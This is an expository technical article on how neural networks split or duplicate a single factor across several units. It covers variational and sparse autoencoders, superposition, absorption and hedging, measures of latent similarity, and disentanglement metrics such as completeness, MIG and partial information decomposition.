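# Feature splitting and feature duplication in learned representations

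## Factors, units and the two kinds of autoencoder

Feature splitting and feature duplication are two ways a neural network can spread a single property of its data over several internal variables. In splitting, each variable covers only part of the property's cases or range, while in duplication, several variables carry the same information about the property on the same inputs. Both make a network harder to interpret, because someone who finds one variable for "wall colour" cannot assume that it is the only one or that it covers every wall. Researchers have met both problems in older work on small networks that compress images and in newer work on tools that break down the internal state of language models.

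A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on until it produces an output. Training adjusts the arithmetic at each step. A learned representation is one of the intermediate lists, taken as a description of the input, and a unit is one coordinate of that list. Nobody decides in advance what a unit will stand for. A factor is a property that varies in the data or in a model's internal state, such as the colour of an object or whether a word starts with S. Matching units with factors is difficult.

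### A dataset with an answer key

The matching is easiest to study where the factors are known. 3D Shapes is a collection of 480,000 computer-generated colour pictures, each showing one object in a room. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) used it to test whether a network can discover unlabelled factors. Six factors completely determine each picture: floor hue, wall hue and object hue (ten values each), size (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen, evenly spaced between −30 and 30 degrees).

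Those counts multiply to exactly 480,000 because every combination appears once, as *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes. The factors are therefore independent, and knowing a picture's wall hue doesn't help predict its floor hue. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) reports that the hues come from a colour circle, so the last value is next to the first, which matters for how many units a hue needs.

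A network trained on these pictures receives each one as 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), although six numbers are enough to describe it. Researchers hope the network will find those six. Kim and Mnih concede that the setting is simplistic, since it leaves out correlated factors and hierarchies of factors, and most real data have both. But it lets researchers check whether the network has found the right factors.

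### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network in two parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that representation alone. Its units also go by the name of latents. The variational autoencoder (VAE), the standard tool in the work on pictures, has few latents and adds noise to them. For a picture $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a noise level $\sigma_j(x)$ for each latent $j$, and the decoder receives

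$$z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\epsilon_j,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution. Training maximises the average over the dataset of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the noisy code that the encoder produces for one picture. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the code is from the prior $p(z)$. The prior is the same for every picture and is usually a standard normal for each latent. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and its objective is then a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this the "evidence lower bound".

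With these choices the KL term for a single latent works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

This is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, and a latent with those values on every picture is pure noise. For the latent to carry information about the picture, the encoder has to spread out the means or reduce the noise, and either change increases the KL term. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each latent as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the information it can transmit. Take a latent whose values have mean zero and variance one over the whole dataset, with $\sigma_j = 0.1$ on every picture. Its average KL term is $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits), which is also the information in a choice among ten equally likely wall hues.

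Raising $\beta$ above 1 gives a β-VAE, which penalizes information in the latents more heavily than an ordinary VAE does. Burgess and colleagues showed the effect on images of a blurry spot on a black canvas, which varied only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two. The four-latent code also had discontinuities, where a small change to one latent could make the spot jump or make two spots appear.

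β-VAEs align their latents with factors, even though the objective has no term for factors. The prior is the same in every direction, so it gives no reason for wall hue to lie along one latent instead of diagonally across two. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) aims to explain this alignment. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder's noise causes it. Some factors improve the reconstruction more than others and should be encoded more precisely, but the encoder sets the noise separately for each latent, so it can treat two factors differently only if they lie on different latents.

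### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as input the activations of another network, usually a language model. These activations are the vector of numbers that one layer produces while the model processes one token (a word or a piece of one). Unlike a VAE, which compresses its input into fewer numbers, an SAE expands its input into more, but nearly all of them must be zero at any one time.

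Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this to a deliberately small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, as the units of a model's own layer are called. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from that layer and trained an SAE to approximate each vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W(x - b) + c\right)_i.$$

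The right-hand formula is the encoder. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix $W$, adds learned offsets, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The left-hand formula is the decoder. Each latent $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$. Since activations are never negative, a latent can never subtract its direction. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely.

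The training loss has two parts:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, known as $L_0$, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers use the total activation as a substitute.

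The substitute also shrinks the latents' values. Suppose an activation vector contains only one decoder direction, with strength $a$. The best value of $f$ minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$ (or zero, if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$). The latent is therefore too low by $\lambda/2$ even in this ideal case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shrinkage with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. The researcher can then choose the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents "died", meaning that they stopped activating altogether.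 Even with countermeasures, 7 per cent of the 16 million died.

TopK also has a drawback, because it activates the same number of latents for a complex token as for a simple one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two later designs that relax this constraint. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs and lets the number vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient.

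In all these versions, the SAE can do well on its loss without finding anything meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering directions densely through the space. This is a good reason to distinguish features from latents. A feature is a property that the model represents, and a latent is a coordinate of the SAE, which may or may not capture a feature. Much of the literature calls both of them features. Shi and colleagues call the SAE's coordinates "latents" because it remains to be shown whether they match the model's features.

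### Why dictionaries are wider than the space they describe

A dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons is usually justified by superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. The layer has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Using these directions causes interference, because each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of the others. If features are rarely active, there is little interference.

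"Toy Models of Superposition" trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

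Shi and colleagues consider an even smaller case, in which two on-off features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. This fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, that happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand inputs for $p = 0.01$. At that value of $p$, a ReLU decoder explains about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

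For someone inspecting neurons one at a time, superposition would show up as polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rightly treats superposition as one hypothesised cause of such neurons, since there are others. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic without any superposition.

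Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss.

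If a layer holds more features than dimensions, principal component analysis and other classical methods that return at most one direction per dimension cannot give every feature its own direction. Researchers therefore use wide dictionaries, but they have to guess the width because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Shi and colleagues stress that extra width supplies candidate directions without showing that these are the model's own features. It also allows several latents to share one factor.

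### One factor, one unit

Both lines of work share the same ideal, in which each factor has one unit and each unit has one factor. A table with a row for every unit and a column for every factor can record how much each unit contributes to predicting each factor. In the perfect table, as *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes it, every column has a single non-zero entry, no row has more than one, and any surplus units have rows of zeros.

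The ideal has two requirements, and a representation can meet either without the other. The first is that each unit should represent only one factor. Suppose a VAE trained on 3D Shapes has one latent that mixes floor hue and wall hue, and no other latent responds to either. Each of those factors is represented by exactly one unit, but that unit represents two factors, so the representation fails the first requirement. Polysemantic units violate the same requirement.

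The second half is that a factor should have only one unit. If two latents both respond only to wall hue, each is clear on its own and its row looks fine, but the column for wall hue shows two latents responding to the same factor. Splitting and duplication are both failures of this second half.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) documents how the names for the two halves vary between authors. Eastwood and colleagues call the first half disentanglement and the second completeness, and score each from 0 to 1. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call them modularity and compactness. They doubt that compactness belongs in the ideal, partly because a network that can store information redundantly has many equally good solutions and is less likely to get stuck in training.

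A model's identifiability determines whether data could ever single out one correct set of factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. For learned representations, researchers usually relax this definition to allow reordering and rescaling, since wall hue is just as readable in the fifth latent as in the second, and on a scale from 0 to 10 as on one from 0 to 1.

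## Splitting, duplication and related cases told apart

A table of units and factors can show that two units respond to wall hue, but not how they share it. They could share it in at least five ways, and the right remedy depends on which. For example, merging two copies loses no information, but merging the two coordinates of a colour wheel makes some colours indistinguishable.

### Five ways for two units to share a factor

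Each table below lists the activations of two units on four inputs. In the first two tables, the inputs contain the factor at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a single ideal unit would have those activations.

Exact copies have the same decoder direction and fire together in a fixed proportion:

| Strength of the factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unit B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

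In the strictest sense of duplication, two units fire together and their contributions add up to what a single unit would supply. The contributions can be in any fixed proportion, such as 30 to 70. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word more loosely for latents that encode "the same or similar concepts", which can include units that never fire together.

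In a partition, the units still share a decoder direction, but they fire on disjoint inputs:

| Strength of the factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Here the boundary is a threshold on the strength, but it could be any division of the inputs, including one that means nothing to a human reader. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At least ten latents shared a binary property of word position. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no visible theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

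A refinement also divides the inputs, but into subtypes that mean something. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". On four illustrative words, the pattern is:

| Word | lamp | lime | Lima | Leeds |
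|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase "l" unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital "L" unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The activations in a refinement look just like those in a partition, but the decoder directions have a shared part ("starts with L") as well as a part of their own (the case of the letter). The pair therefore carries information that a single "starts with L" unit would lack. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of split a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and the finer distinction is useful for some purposes.

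*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting purely by sets of inputs. The narrow units' input sets barely overlap, and their union is roughly the broad unit's input set. Both a meaningless partition and a useful refinement fit this definition.

With joint coordinates, no single unit is enough. Suppose the factor is a hue on a colour circle, unit A has the activation $1 + \cos\theta$ and unit B has $1 + \sin\theta$ (the decoder's offset can remove the added ones):

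| Hue angle θ | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A gives the same output for hues at 90° and 270°, and unit B for hues at 0° and 180°, but together they identify every hue. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this "capture", in which a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve on which a concept's activation vectors lie. They contrast it with "shattering", in which nearly disjoint sets of latents cover different stretches of the curve, and "dilution", in which many overlapping latents cover it and no small group is sufficient. Shattering partitions or refines a continuous factor, while dilution adds redundancy to the division.

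The last case is absorption. A general unit covers most of the factor's cases but is silent on some, where a more specific unit makes its contribution instead:

| Word | sand | sun | salt | short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The decoder direction of the "short" unit is an equal blend of "short" and "starts with S". At an activation of 1.41 (the square root of 2), it adds each feature at a strength of 1, so the reconstruction is exact. Without absorption, the first row would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and the second would be 0, 0, 0, 1.

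Absorption is a partial split, because one case has moved to another unit while the general unit still covers the rest. *Tree SAE* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption in the same way. Its example of splitting is a dictionary with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Its example of absorption is a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily".

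*C²R* (2026) puts splitting and absorption on one scale, α, which measures how much of a feature two latents share. At 0 they share nothing, values between 0 and 1 are partial absorption, and 1 covers both a complete split and full absorption, with the second latent's direction fully aligned with the first's. The two phenomena are related, as the scale implies, but alignment is a poor measure of absorption because absorption depends on which latent fires. If the "short" component of the activation vector were ten times as strong as the "starts with S" component, the blended direction would have a cosine of only 0.1 with "starts with S", and the general latent could still not fire on the word at all.

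### One unit for several factors

Three other phenomena are easy to confuse with these, although they concern one unit that responds to more than one factor. Two of them show up in a table of coloured shapes:

| Input | red triangle | red square | blue triangle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Composite unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A polysemantic unit fires when *either* of two factors is present, here "red" or "triangle", while a composite unit fires only when *both* are. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute composite units to the sparsity penalty, since one active "red triangle" latent incurs a smaller penalty than separate active "red" and "triangle" latents.

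A complete set of composite units also splits the original factors. If the dictionary has one latent for each of the four coloured shapes, "red" splits into "red triangle" and "red square", and "triangle" splits into "red triangle" and "blue triangle". Someone who looked only at colour would see each colour split by shape.

Composite units can show which properties belong to the same object. Separate units for "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" would all be active for a picture of a red triangle and a blue square, but also for one of a blue triangle and a red square. Composite units, such as one for "red triangle", distinguish the two pictures. Elhage and colleagues mention this binding problem but leave it open, so it would be premature to treat every composite unit as a mistake.

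In work on SAEs, splitting usually means that one latent in a narrow dictionary becomes several in a wider one. This definition includes some changes that don't split a factor. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for the word "bank" that becomes one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. The original latent was polysemantic, and the wider dictionary separated its two distinct factors.

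The third phenomenon is hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated it in *Feature Hedging* (2025) with an SAE that had a single latent. They trained it on vectors built from two perpendicular features of equal strength. The first feature was present in a quarter of the inputs, and the second was present in a fifth of those and in no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also included the second at about a quarter of the first's weight.

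A calculation that leaves out the offsets and the sparsity penalty shows why. A latent that represents only the first feature misses the second on the 5 per cent of inputs where it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.05. The best single direction gives the second feature 0.24 times the weight of the first, and its error is 0.038. Reconstructing both features imperfectly therefore gives a lower loss than reconstructing one of them perfectly. When the second feature was more likely to occur without the first than with it, the latent included a *negative* amount of the second.

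Hedging and absorption both make related features harder to tell apart, but they have different causes. Hedging is caused by the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, while absorption is caused by the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the dictionary gets wider. Hedging puts the unwanted feature into both the encoder and the decoder of a latent, whereas absorption changes when the general latent fires but leaves its decoder direction intact.

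The hedging study uses this last difference to measure hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE given the same extra training without new latents. They also subtracted the shift along random directions. Some hedging remained at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, with much more at 4,096 and below. Choosing a narrower dictionary is therefore not enough to escape absorption.

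Whether a merged latent is an error depends on what the SAE is supposed to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that the language model may itself merge correlated features, in which case an SAE that also merges them is describing the model correctly. In the experiment with two features, researchers know in advance whether merging is an error, but in Gemma they don't.

### Three senses of "the same"

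Sorting real latents into these categories requires a way to compare them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses three measures. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, and let $d_j$ be its unit-length decoder direction.

The first measure is the decoder cosine $\langle d_j, d_k \rangle$, which is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second is co-activation, the average product of the two activations after dividing each by its typical size. With the root-mean-square activation $r_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}$ as the typical size, it is

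$$\rho_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_j}{r_j} \cdot \frac{h_k}{r_k}\right].$$

This is 0 when the latents never fire on the same input and 1 when their activations always have the same ratio. It can't be negative, because activations can't be.

The third measure compares what the latents do to the model's output. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation vector $a$ into the output. Removing latent $j$'s contribution changes the output by

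$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big).$$

The causal similarity of two latents is the average inner product of $e_j$ and $e_k$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 in the same way as co-activation. It is 1 when the two removals always change the output in the same direction and in a fixed proportion, and −1 when they always change it in opposite directions.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove, with one example at each extreme, that decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. The partition by strength shown earlier has a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. In the opposite example, the activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular directions and $z$ is the strength of the factor. One latent has the direction $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both have the activation $z$,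 so their decoder cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

The second pair counts as duplication because the two latents carry the same information about the factor on every input. But neither is redundant for the reconstruction, since removing one loses half of the vector's squared length. Replacing both with a single latent that points along $g_1 + g_2$ removes the duplication.

The standard way to look for copies, as Barez and colleagues suggest, is to search for pairs with a high decoder cosine and use co-activation as possible "complementary evidence". But a search by cosine alone would report the partition as a pair of copies and miss the perpendicular pair, so identifying copies requires checking co-activation too.

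Causal similarity is partly tied to co-activation. Suppose each removal is small enough for the output to respond approximately in proportion. Then the change in the output is $-h_j J d_j$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation vector. If $J$ is the same for every input, it can be taken outside the average, and the linearised causal similarity splits into two factors:

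$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk} \cdot \cos(J d_j, J d_k).$$

The absolute value of a cosine is at most 1, so $|s_{jk}| \le \rho_{jk}$. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have a high causal similarity, whatever their directions.

Two latents can have a high decoder cosine without having similar effects. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two directions that share a large component and have a small component with opposite signs. If the shared component does not affect the output, the two latents have opposite effects. When the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, the decoder cosine is 0.98, but the linearised causal similarity is $-\rho_{jk}$. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects.

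Applied to the pairs in the five tables, with a constant Jacobian, the measures give:

| Arrangement | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Linearised causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partition | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement | usually between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint coordinates (perpendicular directions) | 0 | 0.67 | between −0.67 and 0.67 |
| Absorption | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

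The partition has a causal similarity of zero because the measure compares the two units' effects on the *same* input, and at least one of those effects is always zero. Both units still push the output in the same direction whenever they fire, so a low causal similarity is not evidence that two latents have different functions.

Language models are not linear, so their Jacobian changes from input to input. The bound then holds for a weighted co-activation, which counts an input more heavily when the output is sensitive to the two directions at that input. For larger removals, the bound also has an error term. The examples are constructed, so they prove that the measures can disagree but don't show how often they do in trained SAEs.

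Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) from SAEs trained on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, and checked which measures grouped the nine latents correctly. Decoder cosine failed to group them correctly, but the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the groups clearly, as did a statistical model of which latents fire together or exclude each other. Nine latents are a small sample, but the failure of decoder cosine is what the theory predicts when latents cover different parts of a curve.

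Refinement and absorption can look identical in the table of measures. Comparing each part with an undivided unit from another dictionary helps tell them apart. For a partition, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the co-activation between the whole and a part is the square root of the part's share of the whole's total squared activation. In the example with strengths 1 to 4, the shares are 5/30 and 25/30, which give co-activations of 0.41 and 0.91, so the larger part could easily be mistaken for the whole. In the absorption example, an undivided "starts with S" unit has a co-activation of 0.87 with the general unit that has a gap and 0.5 with the "short" unit.

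### Borderline cases

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, became three latents in a wider dictionary. The count alone doesn't determine the type of split. If the three latents respond to recognisably different kinds of base64 and their decoder directions reflect the difference, the split is a refinement. If the directions are the same and the boundaries between the latents are arbitrary, it is a partition. If all three fire on the same strings in fixed proportions, they are copies.

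Two latents that each cover half of the colour wheel are a split, or shattering in the terms of Bhalla and colleagues. This case is harder to classify because neither latent can identify every hue, which is also true of joint coordinates. But for any one picture, one latent carries all the information about the hue while the other stays at a constant value. With sine and cosine, most hues need both readings. If the constant value is zero, co-activation also shows the difference, since it is 0 for the half-wheel pair and 0.67 for the sine and cosine pair in the table.

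The "starts with S" unit that does not fire on "short" passes the set-based test for splitting, because it and the "short" unit fire on disjoint words and together cover every word that starts with S. It counts as absorption because the general unit still looks like a detector for the whole factor. The difference between absorption and a complete split is a matter of degree. If other specific units also took over "sand", "sun" and "salt", the general unit would have nothing left to fire on, and the absorption would become a complete split.

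## How completeness is measured, and why independent latents can still share a factor

Dozens of trained VAEs have too many pairs of latents to sort by hand into copies, partitions and refinements. Most research on VAEs has instead used one score per factor, which is high when a single latent carries the factor and low when several do. These scores differ in how they treat copies, and one common way of computing them misses exact copies.

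### The completeness score

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed the completeness score. The first step is to train a regressor for each factor, which predicts the factor's value from all $n$ latents. The regressor also gives each latent an importance. In a linear regression this is the size of the latent's weight, and in a random forest (an average of many decision trees) it is how often the trees split on that latent. If $p_{ij}$ is latent $j$'s share of the total importance for factor $i$, the completeness of the factor is

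$$C_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij} \log_n p_{ij}.$$

The sum is the negative of the entropy of the shares, and the base $n$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. With ten latents, the score is 1 if one latent has all the importance, because every term in the sum is zero. The score is $1 + \log_{10} 0.5$, or about 0.70, if two latents share the importance equally, and 0 if all ten do. Shares of 90 and 10 per cent give 0.86.

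The score depends on the number of latents as well as on how the factor is split among them. Two equal shares score 0.50 with 4 latents, 0.70 with 10 and 0.92 with 4,096, so raw scores from codes of different widths aren't comparable. The quantity $n^{1-C_i}$ is easier to interpret because it converts the score into an equivalent number of equal shares, which is 2 in this example at any width.

Eastwood and Williams tested the score on 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot, which varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. They compared four models with ten latents each. With random forests, average completeness was 0.52 for principal component analysis, 0.75 for an ordinary VAE, 0.76 for a β-VAE and 0.87 for InfoGAN, an image generator trained to keep information about its latents in the images. If latents shared each factor equally, these scores would correspond to about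 3.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.3 latents per factor, respectively. Even InfoGAN used three latents for the horizontal viewing angle, which covers a full circle.

Ridgeway and Mozer's compactness is nearly the same property as completeness, but it allows a factor "only one or a few" latents. They accept that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret, but they argue that it is the wrong requirement for factors such as angles, and they don't score it. They also dislike that completeness depends on how someone sets the penalty strength in the linear regression and the depth of the trees.

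### Scores based on a gap

Two other popular scores use only the top two latents for each factor. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes the general method of building a matrix relating factors to latents, then taking the gap between the two largest entries in a row or column.

The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the matrix with mutual information $I(v_i; z_j)$, the amount by which knowing latent $z_j$ reduces the uncertainty about factor $v_i$. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the latents with the most and second most information about the factor, then

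$$\text{MIG}_i = \frac{I(v_i; z_{(1)}) - I(v_i; z_{(2)})}{H(v_i)},$$

where the entropy $H(v_i)$ is the total uncertainty about the factor. For wall hue, this is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score uses $R^2$ instead, the fraction of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit on one latent explains. It takes the difference between the two highest values without dividing by anything. Both scores are averages over all factors.

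If two latents are equal copies, the best and second-best entries are the same, so MIG and SAP are both 0. Completeness with ten latents stays at 0.70. Carbonneau and colleagues checked this with codes of eight latents that they wrote by hand, with either two or four copies of every factor:

| Code | Completeness (random forest) | Completeness (lasso) | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of each factor | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
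| Four copies of each factor | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The random-forest values are close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula gives for equal shares when there are eight latents in total. MIG and SAP correctly penalise the copies but don't show how many there are, because the gap depends only on the two highest-scoring latents.

MIG also doesn't distinguish two latents that copy a factor from two that each cover half of it. Suppose two latents each cover five of the ten wall hues and stay constant for the rest. Each carries 1.50 nats about the hue, so MIG is 0, as it is for two copies. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* proposes a metric that gives these cases different scores. It divides each latent's information about the factor by the information in the whole code, then subtracts the root mean square of all the other latents' values from the largest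 value. Among ten latents, two copies would score 0.67 and the two halves 0.43. The lower score for the halves makes sense because neither identifies every hue, but a low score alone still doesn't show whether the factor was copied or divided.

### How a sparse regressor hides a copy

The table also shows a perfect completeness score for codes that contain many copies. Both perfect scores come from the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of its weights. Eastwood and Williams used the lasso alongside random forests because it encourages a sparse mapping from latents to factors.

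Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which encourages the regression to discard duplicated information. But if latents A and B both equal the factor, the penalty alone does not favor dropping one. The prediction $w_A A + w_B B$ depends only on the sum of the two weights, and so does the penalty $|w_A| + |w_B|$ if neither weight is negative. Weights of 1 and 0 are therefore as good as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the result depends on the fitting algorithm. A common algorithm adjusts one weight at a time. If it starts with A, it gives A all the weight it can, and adding weight to B then brings no improvement. The importance shares are 1 and 0, so the score does not reflect the copy.

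The lasso also hides a slightly noisy copy, because it favors the cleaner latent. A penalty on the *squared* weights would expose the copy. That penalty is 1 for weights of 1 and 0 but only 0.5 for two weights of 0.5, so the regression would share the importance equally between the two latents. Random forests also tend to expose the copy, because different trees split on different copies.

The lasso can also make noise look structured. When Carbonneau and colleagues replaced the whole code with random numbers, its completeness was still above 0.3. The regression predicted almost nothing, but its few accidental weights were uneven enough to look concentrated on particular latents. Completeness scores should therefore be reported with the prediction error.

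### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A more direct test for copies is to compare what one latent reveals about a factor with what all the other latents reveal together. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, do this by splitting the information about a factor into four parts. For latent $z_j$ and the group of all other latents, they are:

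- the unique information in $z_j$, which the others lack
- the unique information in the others, which $z_j$ lacks
- the redundant information, available from $z_j$ and also from the others
- the synergistic information, available only from $z_j$ and the others in combination.

The four parts add up to the information in the whole code. The information in $z_j$ alone is its unique part plus the redundant part, and the same holds for the others. That makes three equations for four unknowns, and information theorists haven't agreed on a fourth. Tokui and Sato therefore work with bounds, which follow from the requirement that no part can be negative. For example, the redundant information must be at least

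$$I(v; z_j) + I(v; z_{\text{others}}) - I(v; z_{\text{all}}).$$

Wall hue illustrates how the parts differ. The ten hues are numbered from 0 to 9 around the colour circle, and the table gives the information in nats for six noise-free ways to store the hue in two latents. Where the equations allow a range of redundancies, the table uses the smallest.

| What the two latents record | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | MIG |
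|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hue; nothing | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The hue; the hue | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hues 0 to 4; hues 5 to 9 | 0.80 + 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of the hue angle; sine | 0.69 + 0.55 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Odd or even; which pair (0–1, 2–3 and so on) | 0.69 + 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Last digit of wall hue plus floor hue; floor hue | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

In the last row, neither latent carries any information about the wall hue by itself. But if the sum ends in 3 and the floor hue is 8, the wall hue must be 5. MIG is 0 both for this code and for exact copies, although only the copies could be merged safely.

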